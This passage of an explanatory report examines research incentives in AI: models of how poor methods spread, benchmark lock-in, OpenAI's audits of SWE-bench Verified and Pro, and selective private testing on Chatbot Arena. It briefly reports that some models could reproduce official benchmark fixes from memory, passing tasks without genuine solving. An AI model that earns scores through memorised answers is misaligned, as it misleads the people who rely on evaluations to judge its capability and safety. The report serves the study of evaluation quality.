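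To find out why, they compared careful laboratories (effort 75) with careless ones (effort 15), without any evolution. With enough replication, the careful laboratories could do better on average, but the highest scores still went to lucky careless laboratories. "Not everyone gets caught," Smaldino told Science News for *Blame bad incentives for bad science*. Since the top laboratory in each draw founds the next one, a better average doesn't help careful methods spread.

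The result therefore depends on a winner-takes-all career system, which may fairly describe competition for the most prestigious posts. In a field where a solid record was enough for a permanent job, replication would have a better chance of limiting the spread of poor methods.

Smaldino and McElreath's original simulation also had a bug. They reported that replication crept up to about 8% of studies when laboratories could evolve their own replication rates. Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the simulation from its written description and got a different result, because the original program had ignored each laboratory's own replication rate and always used the starting value. In the corrected version, effort still collapses, but replication climbs to nearly 100% of studies and then falls again. Quick, careless replications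 earn the most credit at first, but once effort is low enough, careless new findings earn even more.

Smaldino and McElreath acknowledged the error in a formal correction (2023). The error doesn't affect the runs with fixed replication rates, and the main conclusion still holds. But it went uncorrected for more than six years in an influential paper about research quality. Kohrt and colleagues doubt that a simple code review would have found it.

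### When careful laboratories win

Smaldino and McElreath assume that effort only helps a laboratory avoid mistakes. Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, let it also help a laboratory choose what to study. A laboratory that reads widely and works out its theory should waste less time on bad ideas. In their version, the chance that a hypothesis is true depends on effort:

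chance of being true = (b₀ + b₁ × (e − 1)) / e

In these simulations, the least careful laboratory picks a true hypothesis 1% of the time, and the most careful ones approach 25%. Effort now increased over time, and false positives stayed rare. When every laboratory was given the better hypotheses regardless of its effort, methods again decayed. Careful laboratories survived only when their care gave them better hypotheses than others had.

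Carelessness is stable in this model too, but so is care if a field starts out careful enough. Smaldino and McElreath's model is a case of rewards, because cutting corners always gives researchers an advantage. Stewart and Plotkin's is closer to lock-in, since a single large push could make a careless field careful for good. Which model fits AI better depends on whether careful AI researchers find enough good ideas to make up for the time that care takes. Nobody seems to have measured this.

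### What happened in psychology

Smaldino and McElreath's main real-world evidence concerns statistical power, the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size. The psychologist Jacob Cohen complained in 1962 that his colleagues' studies had far too little of it. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of published papers in the social and behavioural sciences from 1960 to 2011. Average power to detect small effects was 0.24, so a typical study would miss such an effect about three times out of four. Power showed no upward trend over those five decades, even though the problem and its usual remedy, more participants, were well known.

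Low statistical power may help a researcher's career. *Simple changes of individual studies can improve the reproducibility*, which surveys models of this kind, reports that researchers in Higginson and Munafò's model did best by pursuing new results with small studies of 10% to 40% power. The observed average power falls in that range, but the match is loose because power depends on the assumed effect size.

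The data stop in 2011, however, just before psychology's replication crisis, when failures to repeat well-known findings became a public embarrassment. Research practices then improved. In *One Decade Into the Replication Crisis, How Have Psychological Results Changed?* (2025), Bogdan examined 240,355 psychology papers from 2004 to 2024 and found that the share of significant results that only just passed the usual threshold (p-values between 0.01 and 0.05) fell in every branch of the field. Such results replicate less often. In the Association for Psychological Science's *How Psychological Study Results Have Changed Since the Replication Crisis Began*, Bogdan writes that the median sample in social psychology grew from between 80 and 100 people to about 250. *A Systematic Review on the Evolution of Power Analysis Practices* found that 10% of sampled papers from 2015 and 2016 reported a calculation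 of statistical power, compared with 30% from 2020 and 2021.

Psychologists were still under pressure to publish during this time. Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019), in *Open science and modified funding lotteries*, cite a Canadian study in which newly hired cognitive psychologists had an average of 10 publications in 2006–2011 and 28 by 2016. The study covers only one specialty in one country, but it suggests that methods can improve while the pressure grows. *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* presents decline as inevitable only if nothing else changes, and psychology did change in other ways. Leading journals now publish stronger results than other journals, after previously publishing weaker ones. Some journals also began to require authors to justify their sample sizes.

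Practice improved as journals changed what they accepted, which is what one would expect if rewards were the cause. This isn't proof, because online recruitment has also made large samples cheaper for some kinds of study.

One of Bogdan's findings fits less well. Researchers at the highest-ranked universities still tend to publish the weakest p-values. Bogdan attributes about two-thirds of this to a preference for laborious, expensive and subtle topics. So top universities seem to value effort, but not necessarily the kind that makes results reliable.

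### Rewarding what nobody can easily measure

In 2019, Smaldino and colleagues added grants to the simulation to test whether funders could counteract any damage done by publication counts. Laboratories now needed money to run studies, and the funder could choose the laboratory with the most papers, the one with the lowest false-positive rate, or one at random.

Awarding funding at random was hardly better in the long run than rewarding publication. A lottery removes one source of pressure, but productive laboratories still founded the new ones, and it did not offset this. Funding the most rigorous laboratories worked well, especially when grants were small and laboratories had to keep earning them. A lottery with an entry requirement also worked. In many cases, excluding laboratories with false-positive rates of 30% or more cut the share of false findings by 60% compared with a pure lottery.

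Better publication practices alone helped less. Publishing negative results helped only if journals accepted them about as readily as positive ones, and peer review helped only if reviewers caught nearly every error. Even then, the published literature usually improved more than the laboratories did.

These results are probably too optimistic. The 2019 model omits the assumption that careful work is slower, and Smaldino and colleagues expect restoring it to weaken the benefits. A laboratory at effort 1 would still publish 1.6 times as much as one at effort 75 under the 2016 equations if journals accepted every result, positive or negative. The funder in the simulation can also look up each laboratory's true false-positive rate, which no real funder can do.

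In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom considered a worker who divides effort between two tasks when the employer can measure only one. Suppose how tiring the work is depends only on the total effort. An extra hour is then equally tiring on either task, so the worker spends it on whichever pays more. If the employer pays only for the measured task, the worker drops the other entirely. A stronger incentive can therefore leave the employer worse off even though it makes people work harder.

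Holmström and Milgrom's best-known example is teachers. If schools pay teachers by their pupils' test scores, teachers may stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer who needs both easily measured and hard-to-measure work may do best to pay a fixed salary. Most people will do some work without a bonus, and if neither task earns one, they have no reason to neglect one for the other.

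A hiring committee can count papers and compare benchmark scores much more easily than it can judge construct validity. Rewarding papers and scores could therefore give researchers a reason to spend less time on validity. Unlike natural selection, this mechanism requires researchers to respond to rewards, but it could take effect within months.

It also fits AI research better in one respect, because "low effort" poorly describes people who train enormous models and run dozens of comparisons. In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) argues that reviewers often treat scale and complexity as signs of depth, while negative results and experiments that explain how a method works go underreported. The paper does not measure this. If the argument is right, AI researchers put great effort into whatever reviewers can see.

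### How well the argument fits AI

Natural selection can spread poor methods in AI only if publications help careers, researchers pass on their methods, and careful work leads to fewer publications. The evidence that publications help careers is decent, though most of it covers computer science as a whole.

In *Gender, Productivity, and Prestige in Computer Science Faculty Hiring Networks*, Way, Larremore and Clauset (2016) studied 2,659 people who started their first faculty jobs in North American computer science departments between 1970 and 2011. They modelled how candidates were matched to openings each year. The strongest influences on these matches were the difference in prestige between the candidate's old and new universities and the candidate's productivity, measured by number of papers relative to others in the same subfield. The data include only people who got jobs, and the paper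 count runs to a year after they started, so it includes some papers that the hiring committee can't have seen. All the hiring predates the current AI boom.

More recent evidence is mostly testimony. In *SE Research is a Complex Ecosystem*, Shaw, Maher and Webster (2026) write that a new PhD needs "10 good papers" to get a good academic interview, and that the same is true of industry jobs. They are describing software engineering and give the number as common wisdom. According to *Recent Advances, Applications and Open Challenges in Machine Learning for Health* (2025), participants in a symposium on the subject complained that publish-or-perish culture rewards quantity over quality. Some universities have formal rules. Computer science doctoral students at the Technion in Israel need a first-author paper at a top-tier conference before they can defend their thesis, and that tier contains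 about 6% of all ranked conferences, according to *Beyond Journals* (2026). But requiring one excellent paper is very different from rewarding ten, and may even encourage care.

Prestige also affects how methods spread. Way and colleagues report that only 12% of computer science faculty worked at a more prestigious university than the one that trained them. According to *Author Growth Outstrips Publication Growth in Computer Science* (2019), Stanford, Berkeley, MIT and Carnegie Mellon trained a much larger share of faculty than of PhDs overall. If students inherit methods, the habits of a few departments will spread widely, whether they are good or bad. But when a degree from a famous university helps candidates regardless of their methods, hiring selects less strongly for productive methods.

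*An Open Review of OpenReview* (2020) examined the role of institutional prestige in decisions at the machine-learning conference ICLR. Reviewers' scores showed no meaningful trend with the rank of the authors' institution. But area chairs, who make the final decisions, were more likely to accept papers from top-ten institutions than papers with the same scores from elsewhere. Most of the difference came from Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Cornell. The comparison uses reviewers' scores to measure quality, but the area chairs may have noticed strengths that the scores missed.

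There seems to be no comparable evidence on how much papers and citations matter for promotion, pay or visas in AI. In safety research, nobody appears to have measured even whether researchers who run careful tests, repeat other people's tests or publish null results end up with better or worse jobs. The claim that rewards discourage such work is therefore inferred from other sciences. Chu and colleagues even found a link between working code and faster citations, which hints that some kinds of care are rewarded.

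The model also fits AI badly in some ways. In the simulation, a replication takes as long as a new study. Smaldino and McElreath thought replication would be enough only if laboratories repeated every published study several times, which is impractical for experiments on people. AI researchers can often rerun a test using only some computing time. Chu and colleagues' testers, for instance, got the code working within four hours for most of the safety benchmarks they tried. Running the code doesn't by itself confirm the results, and tests on the largest models can be expensive, but routine checking is much more realistic in AI than in psychology.

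However, rerunning a study catches only some errors, even when it is easy to do. A second study can expose a false positive in the simulation, but many weak AI evaluations report a correct number that doesn't support the claim based on it. For example, rerunning a refusal test that only searches for stock phrases won't make it a better measure of refusal.

The size of the advantage also depends on how often new ideas work. In the worked example, the careless laboratory publishes 8.7 times as much as the careful one if the base rate is 0.1, but 2.8 times as much if it is 0.5. Nobody knows the base rate for AI research, and it probably differs a lot between, for example, a small adjustment to a training method and a new theory of how models reason.

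Industry is the largest gap in the argument. Companies can judge candidates by their code, their interviews and the systems they have built. Shaw and colleagues think paper counts matter there too, but there is little evidence on what AI companies look for. Employees who write system cards don't need a conference to accept their work. Academic careers may have shaped the habits these employees brought with them, but competition for academic jobs can't explain why a company leaves out an unflattering test result.

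One remedy within universities is to count fewer papers. The Computing Research Association, which represents North American computing departments, has called for employers to judge candidates on three to five papers. John Hopcroft, a computer scientist, has suggested picking three at random from the candidate's list, so that any weak paper could count against the candidate. Shaw and colleagues say the association's call hasn't worked on its own, because funders, university rankings and other employers kept rewarding high paper counts. A student who wrote only three careful papers because one department promised to judge candidates that way would still look unproductive to other departments.

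## Why researchers keep using benchmarks they distrust

A benchmark is useful partly for its quality and partly because other researchers use it. Popularity alone can therefore keep a poor benchmark in use after everyone has noticed its faults.

### A game with two benchmarks

The following game is only an illustration, and its numbers are made up. Suppose a benchmark is worth its quality plus three times the share of colleagues who use it. The old benchmark has a quality of 1 and the new one has a quality of 2. If a share s of colleagues has moved to the new benchmark, then

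value of the old benchmark = 1 + 3(1 − s)

value of the new benchmark = 2 + 3s

| Share on the new benchmark | Old one is worth | New one is worth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 |
| One sixth | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| One third | 3 | 3 |
| Half | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| All | 1 | 5 |

Suppose each researcher gets a benefit of 4 if everyone uses the old benchmark and 5 if everyone uses the new one. The first to switch gets only 2, because nobody else has results on the new benchmark to compare with. A researcher gains by switching only once more than a third of colleagues have switched.

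A complete switch would last, since anyone who went back alone would get 1 instead of 5. But partway through, when a third of colleagues have moved, both benchmarks are worth only 3, so even the people who stayed with the old one are worse off than before. A researcher could therefore favour a complete switch and still resist a partial one.

A moderately better benchmark may not replace the old one, but a much better one would. If the new benchmark had quality q, the share of researchers who must use it to make switching worthwhile would be (4 − q)/6. This share falls to zero at a quality of 4, and above that, researchers would switch even if no one else had.

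The game also limits everyone to one benchmark, whereas real researchers can report two. If a second test takes only a few hours of computing time, the new benchmark can spread while papers continue to report the old one alongside it. The game is more realistic when each test requires a lot of resources or a paper has room for only one main result.

Popular methods have real advantages. In *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) point out that established methods come with years of tuned settings, training recipes and testing conventions. Researchers with a really new approach have to rebuild much of this just to make a fair comparison. Lotfi and colleagues use the economic term "increasing returns" for the way such early advantages build up.

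### How far researchers converge on the same datasets

If popularity matters this much, researchers should concentrate on a few benchmarks. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Koch, Denton and colleagues checked this with Papers With Code, a public catalogue of machine-learning papers and the datasets they use. For each of 133 tasks, such as image generation, they measured how unevenly researchers spread their work across datasets.

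Their measure was the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. If researchers use dataset i a total of xᵢ times, and there are n datasets with an average of x̄ uses, then

G = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all i and j) / (2n²x̄)

Koch and colleagues multiplied the Gini coefficient by n/(n − 1), where n is the number of datasets, to correct for small samples. The result is 0 if researchers use all the datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one. For example, if they use one dataset 70 times and three others 10 times each, the corrected coefficient is 0.60. The median task in 2020 also had a coefficient of 0.60. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015.

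The coefficient can rise even if nobody stops using the smaller datasets. If six new datasets appear in the example and researchers use each of them once, the leading dataset's share falls from 70% to 66%, but the coefficient rises to 0.79. Koch and colleagues controlled for the number of papers on a task but not for the number of datasets, so some of the rise may come from new datasets that hardly anyone used. That would also fit the game, in which people stay with the old benchmarks even though new ones exist.

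They also found that researchers often borrow datasets from other tasks even when purpose-made ones exist. In the median task, 62.5% of the different datasets in use were made for that task, yet 57.8% of papers used borrowed ones. In image generation, only 7.49% of papers used a dataset designed for image generation.

In a separate count, Koch and colleagues found 43,140 uses of datasets across 26,535 papers, and more than half were of datasets from twelve institutions. This is consistent with the link between prominent authors and faster citations for safety benchmarks. It is also ambiguous in the same way, because large datasets are expensive and some need material that few institutions hold, such as medical records or logs from self-driving cars.

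None of this proves lock-in. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may share a dataset because it is the best one available, and that a field needs many people working on the same test to find out whether the test is any good. Showing lock-in would require evidence that researchers used datasets they considered worse, and a catalogue of papers doesn't contain their opinions. The trend was also weaker in language tasks, the area most of today's prominent AI systems come from, and even its direction there depended on the statistical model. The data end in 2020, before today's chatbots were released.

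### How scores displaced other ways of judging work

Researchers didn't always judge a method by its benchmark score. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) draws on interviews with 45 people who had worked in or around AI since its early decades, and tracks topics across 90,000 papers from 1993 to 2018.

Benchmarks replaced a poor system for judging research. Before the late 1980s, managers at DARPA often lacked the expertise to assess the research they were funding. Researchers kept a code of silence against embarrassing one another in front of the managers, so the managers judged the work by body language, favoring confident talks that held the room over nervous, rambling ones.

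In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget for speech recognition, proposed a contest on recordings that the competitors had not heard. His colleague Charles Wayne organised the first one in 1987. Carnegie Mellon University entered a system of hand-written rules, and the company BBN entered a statistical model, a type of system that linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering". The statistical model won narrowly that year and easily the next, when Wayne invited five more teams. The two contests did more to settle the dispute over such models than years of argument had done.

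For a while, researchers kept using other standards alongside the contests. Pat Langley, the founding editor of the field's first journal, asked for theoretical and psychological evaluation as well as test results. Papers often included a learning curve, a graph of accuracy against the amount of training data, so researchers got credit for methods that learned from few examples. According to Koch and Peterson, tables of accuracy scores have largely replaced learning curves, and beating the best previous score became necessary, but not sufficient, for publication at the main conferences.

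In 2012, a neural network won the ImageNet contest by a wide margin. Papers on neural networks multiplied while work on other approaches stagnated. Koch and Peterson partly blame benchmarking for this. If a contribution counts only when it beats the best score, the safest career choice is to start from the current best system and improve it slightly. A later version of their history, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, adds a feedback loop. Large neural networks score well but are hard to understand, so peers find it harder to judge them by anything except their scores.

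If that is right, the problem is worse than in the game, because the alternatives to scoring have weakened and researchers have less to switch to. But counts of papers show only when neural networks took over. The networks might have taken over under any system of evaluation, because they worked better once researchers had fast graphics chips and large datasets, which Koch and Peterson also count among the causes.

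Scores also attract researchers regardless of what their colleagues do. Campolo (2025), in *State-of-the-Art*, retells a story from the linguist Mark Liberman about the early contests. Researchers at first resented having funders rank them, but soon tested their own systems as often as they could. Liberman called the cycle of training and testing "addictive". Campolo offers only hypotheses about why, but the main one, that a benchmark gives an instant, unambiguous answer and ends arguments, is plausible.

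### What users of leaderboards say

Finding out whether researchers are locked in requires asking what they think of the rankings they use. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer scientists about language model leaderboards. All were students or postdocs, recruited through the University of Waterloo and through other participants.

Sadeghi and colleagues' main claim is that all eight participants distrusted leaderboards but used them anyway as a rough guide. Their detailed results don't quite support this. They recorded sceptical use for six of the eight, and only three used rankings to narrow down their choice of model. Five had known little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand, and one of them had never checked a ranking. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from colleagues.

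All three participants who worked on natural language processing said that reviewers expect comparisons with the best current models, and one called this "a tradition". Participants from human–computer interaction and from systems and privacy research reported no such pressure. One explained that reviewers in human–computer interaction accept that the models in a paper may no longer be the newest.

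With only two or three people per field, this evidence is suggestive at best. It roughly fits lock-in, where neighbouring fields settle on different conventions and individuals follow the local one whatever they privately believe. It also fits an explanation based on individual rewards, since a paper that pleases reviewers gets published. To separate the two, somebody would have to ask the reviewers whether they too would prefer a different standard. Asking for a comparison with strong models is reasonable, but it does harm when the benchmark is poor or when, as one participant reported, reviewers ask why a university team didn't use a larger model that it couldn't afford.

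### Leaving SWE-bench

Lock-in is better studied through a case where somebody stops using a benchmark. SWE-bench, a programming test from 2023, uses real bug reports from 12 open-source projects. The model is given a report and the code and must write a fix, which is then checked with tests the model hasn't seen. Some of those tests rejected correct answers, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems and kept 500. This version, SWE-bench Verified, became a standard item in product announcements. On 19 February 2026, in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison still called SWE-bench one of the benchmarks that "the labs love to list".

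Four days later OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting its scores on SWE-bench Verified, and urged other developers to stop too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the reasons. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. It picked 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers examined each one. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. One test, for example, imported a function called `get_annotation` that the bug report never mentioned, so a correct fix that didn't use that name would fail.

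The 59.4% applies only to problems that a model tended to get wrong. It comes to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark. If the other problems were sound, a perfect programmer who couldn't guess the unstated requirements would score about 84%, less than three points above the best model's score.

Models had also seen some of the answers. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. Each model could reproduce the official fix or the exact wording of the task for some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash once did this when given only the problem's ID. In earlier tests, GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

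OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, while warning that it was imperfect. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, also used the test for its public dashboard of AI progress and described the process in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

In July, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit, in which an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Engineers, with five assigned to each task, judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). The engineers checked only the flagged tasks, so the other 445 may include more broken ones.

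Some of the broken tests rejected good fixes, and others checked so little that incomplete fixes passed. The best score on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that scores 80.3% passes 587 tasks, so even if it solved all 531 that the agents had not judged broken, it must also have passed at least 56 of the broken ones.

This case is weak evidence for lock-in, because OpenAI abandoned the standard test on its own. OpenAI is very different from the lone researcher in the game, since people pay attention to whatever it reports. But its move failed because the replacement, SWE-bench Pro, wasn't good enough. After the second audit, OpenAI named no other benchmark and instead asked others to build better ones, with experienced developers writing the problems. That fits the explanation that good methods don't exist yet, or at least that they are expensive to make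 and check. Ignorance also played a part, since OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro before auditing it this closely.

Both audits came when the best models were scoring around 80%, although the faults had been there from the beginning. While scores are low, broken tasks hardly affect comparisons between models, because the models fail most of the sound tasks too. A company may also be slower to question a test while its scores are still rising.

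The research institute Epoch AI still lists SWE-bench Verified and runs 484 of its 500 problems, even though it labels the benchmark "Flawed" on the page *SWE-bench Verified*. A benchmark can easily stay in use when reporting one more score takes little extra work.

### When a flawed benchmark still ranks models correctly

Staying with a flawed benchmark may do less harm than its critics think. In the essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt gives the example of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. More than 15,000 papers report results on it, and researchers have found that it ranks popular models in much the same order as the far larger ImageNet. Hardt concludes that benchmarks are useful mainly for ranking models, and that the scores themselves matter much less.

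If two benchmarks rank models in the same order, researchers who only want to know which method to build on gain little from switching to the "better" one. Most of the value then comes from everyone using the same test, so it is sensible to stay with the old one. Koch and colleagues add that shared datasets let researchers at poorer institutions take part, because richer institutions have already paid to collect and label the data.

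Hardt does not extend this defence to the present. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he believes that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be fixed. The stable rankings come from image models that solved a single task. Language-model developers each choose their own training data, so one model may have had more training relevant to the test than another. Many language benchmarks also combine a large number of tasks into one ranking, and in some popular ones, adding a weak model can change the order of the top models.

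Hardt's remedy for unequal practice is to train every model briefly on the same examples of the task before testing it. This makes sense for comparing models' mathematical ability but is much less suitable for safety. A model that has just trained on examples of refusal is no longer the one the company sells, so the test would measure how well it can learn to refuse rather than how often customers will get the company's product to misbehave.

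Even a perfectly stable ranking wouldn't be enough to decide whether a model is safe to release. Suppose two models fail 1% and 2% of the time on a test, but 10% and 20% of the time in use. The test ranks them correctly, but a regulator using the test who allows failure rates of up to 5% would wrongly approve both. Safety rankings also don't seem very stable, since benchmarks for the same safety concept often rank different models best. A ranking can still help a developer with the much smaller task of choosing between two ways of training the same model.

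Faults in ordinary capability tests also matter for safety. OpenAI uses results from such tests to make decisions under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on what safeguards a model needs as it becomes more capable. A programming test that rejects correct answers could make a model look less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is, while leaked answers make a model look more capable than it is.

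Lotfi and colleagues have a more general reason to doubt that the defence carries over to safety. They argue that decades of experience support the link between benchmark scores and real progress in capability, but that nobody has established such a link for safety. They also think the two differ in kind, because whether a system is "aligned" or "safe" depends on standards that people have to work out together, while whether a photograph contains a bird is a fact about the photograph.

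This distinction is too sharp. Whether a chatbot's instructions for making a poison would work is a factual question, just like whether a picture contains a bird, although it is far more dangerous to test. The argument is stronger for bias or political neutrality, where people disagree about what counts as a good answer. But the missing link between scores and outcomes is a problem in both cases.

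### Ideas that benchmarks leave out

Stable rankings also provide no evidence about methods that never reached the benchmark. Lotfi and colleagues focus mostly on these methods. They borrow the term exaptation from biology, where it means a trait that evolved for one purpose and later served another. For instance, bones from the jaws of early mammals' ancestors became part of the middle ear. An idea can be reused this way only if somebody keeps working on it while it looks useless, and the researchers argue that benchmarks make this harder. They call this effect an "exaptation tax".

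They give several examples from AI itself. In the late 1990s many researchers turned from neural networks to support vector machines, a rival method that did better on the benchmarks of the time. Neural networks later became the basis of almost all modern AI. The core of backpropagation, the standard procedure for training them, first appeared in a 1970 master's thesis about rounding errors. "Generative Adversarial Nets", the 2014 paper that introduced an influential method for producing images, made no claim to beat existing methods. One reviewer thought it might not be strong enough, but the conference accepted it.

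All these ideas eventually succeeded, so at most they show that benchmarks delay good ideas, not that they destroy them. A benchmark, ImageNet, also finally brought neural networks back. Lotfi and colleagues concede that nobody can point to the discoveries that were never made, and compare the problem to conservation, where people protect species without knowing which will matter. That is a fair reason to fund some unfashionable work, but it can't show how much the field has lost, or how much of the narrowing comes from benchmarks and how much from the cost of computing power.

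The practical worry for safety research is that people will settle on refusal rates and similar scores before anyone knows whether those are the right things to measure. Lotfi and colleagues suggest that conferences judge papers under several standards, such as one favouring novelty and another favouring benchmark results, and accept the best papers under each. They also suggest choosing partly at random among papers of nearly equal merit.

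### The particular test or the habit of scoring

Companies now quickly change the benchmarks they cite in announcements, so they seem unlikely to be stuck with any particular test. The habit of using scores to prove claims lasts longer than the use of any one benchmark.

New versions of a benchmark can inherit its main fault when they keep its method, as happened with SWE-bench. The original, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro all take tasks from the history of real software projects and use the projects' own tests to judge the answers. OpenAI found tests in all three that required unstated details. The cause is much the same each time. Developers write such tests to check one particular change and don't intend them to recognise every correct solution.

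Lotfi and colleagues cite a study of sixty language-model benchmarks, which found that models commonly scored close to the maximum. Researchers usually respond by building a new benchmark without questioning the method of evaluation. Campolo describes an orderly succession in which harder tests replace easier ones, so researchers always have a current best score to beat.

The game can explain this if the choice is between scores and another kind of evidence. Replacing one test with another is easy because readers already know how to use a score. But if a developer published a detailed argument that its model is safe in ordinary use, with no headline score, few readers could assess it quickly or compare it with what other companies had published. The developer would then be like the player who switches alone and gets 2.

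But the game also assumes that everyone would be happier after switching, and there is little evidence of that here. Sadeghi and colleagues' interviewees mostly wanted better leaderboards. Seven of the eight asked for information about cost, and five wanted separate results for different kinds of task. One suggested adding written reviews alongside the rankings. Eight people are too few to represent a field, and nobody seems to have asked a large sample of researchers whether they would give up a benchmark if their colleagues did too. For now, the simplest reading is that researchers distrust particular scores but still find scoring useful, and that lock-in strengthens a preference they already have.

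Lotfi and colleagues warn that AI regulation is already starting to use benchmark-based evaluation, and that the assumptions behind such evaluation would be far harder to revise there. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark about five months after making it. If a law had required the benchmark, that requirement would probably still be in place.

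## How leaderboards and product announcements reward selective reporting

Even when everyone accepts a benchmark, a developer can choose which of its own results to publish. Every published number may be accurate, but how much a good score means depends on how many attempts the developer made, and readers don't know that.

### The best of ten equal models

Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model, each with a true score of 1,200. The test has random error, so the ten results scatter around 1,200. The published score will be right on average if the developer chooses the version before seeing the results, but too high on average if it publishes the highest result, because that result is the one with the largest upward error.

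If the errors follow a normal curve with standard deviation σ, the expected excess depends only on σ and the number of versions.

| Versions tested | Expected excess of the best | Excess if σ is 6.34 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56σ | 3.6 |
| 5 | 1.16σ | 7.4 |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 9.8 |
| 20 | 1.87σ | 11.8 |
| 50 | 2.25σ | 14.3 |

The first few extra attempts matter most. Going from one version to two adds more than going from 20 to 50.

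### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The 6.34 points in the table come from Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard based on users' votes. A user types a prompt, gets replies from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for rating players from the results of their matches:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

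A model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of votes, and one with a 10-point lead should win 51.4%. The random error in a score is about 347/√n points after n votes between evenly matched models, or 6.34 points after 3,000 votes.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported that some developers had tested many unreleased models on the site and published only the scores they wanted. The researchers collected 5,864 battles from January to March 2025, using a script to ask the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 unreleased models to Meta, ten to Google and seven to Amazon, and found none from academic laboratories. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that can interpret images.

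These counts are approximate, because a model can name the wrong developer and the researchers couldn't match 14 of the unreleased models to any developer. The counts also cover the period just before Meta released its Llama 4 models, so Meta may not usually test this many. Eight of the 13 researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclose this, and say they started the study because one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few battles.

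Singh and colleagues couldn't see the private scores, so they estimated the benefit of private testing with a simulation. They drew the true scores of several versions from a normal distribution centred on 1,200, kept the highest, and averaged the result over 100 repetitions. The main text gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, but an appendix gives 50 points from 20. These figures can't come from the same distribution, because the multipliers in the table above imply a standard deviation of about 65 points for the first and about 27 for the second. An example in the appendix uses a standard deviation of 20, which would give a gain of about 32 points from ten versions once random error is included.

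The size of the gain therefore depends mostly on how much the versions differ, which only the developers know. Most of the gain would also come from choosing a version that voters prefer, rather than from luck. In the example with a standard deviation of 20, that choice accounts for about 29 of the 32 points. Private testing mainly helps a developer find the version that Chatbot Arena's voters like best, which isn't necessarily better at anything else. A competitor with only one attempt has to guess which of its versions voters will like.

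Singh and colleagues also ran two small experiments on the live site. In the first, they submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling the operators that they were the same. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. In the second, two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Two pairs are too few to estimate an average gain, but the first pair shows that luck alone can move a model past several competitors.

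### The operators' reply and the new rules

LMArena, which runs the site, disputed much of this. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain from private testing at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It adds that the scores of the two identical copies (1,069 ± 27 and 1,054 ± about 20) were not substantially different, because their margins of error overlapped.

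The two sides disagree less than they seem to about how much luck alone can raise a score. For 50 identical versions and 3,000 votes, the table gives 14.3 points, and the formula in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an approximation that runs high, gives 17.7. LMArena is right that the copies differed only by ordinary random error, but a developer can exploit that error when it chooses which score to publish. The official ranks offer some protection because they account for margins of error, but a reader comparing scores would still see a 17-point difference.

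The main disagreement is over whether choosing the best version distorts the leaderboard. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note defending the site, objects that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between versions. It argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. This is a good reason to allow private testing, but it hardly supports keeping the results private permanently, since developers would learn just as much if the site published every score once the chosen version was released.

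The two sides also disagree about who could test privately. LMArena says that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had capacity for, and that Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models since January 2025. LMArena's older *Chatbot Arena Policy* did mention "preview testing" with commercial and open-source developers. But LMArena also promised that a future policy would explicitly allow everyone to test multiple versions, which suggests that the existing one hadn't made this clear and that some laboratories may not have known they could.

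The rules have since changed. In its September 2025 policy, LMArena (2025) states that all developers may test several versions of a model before release. If a model collected its votes before release, the site marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. The site also keeps a public list of models it has retired from battles.

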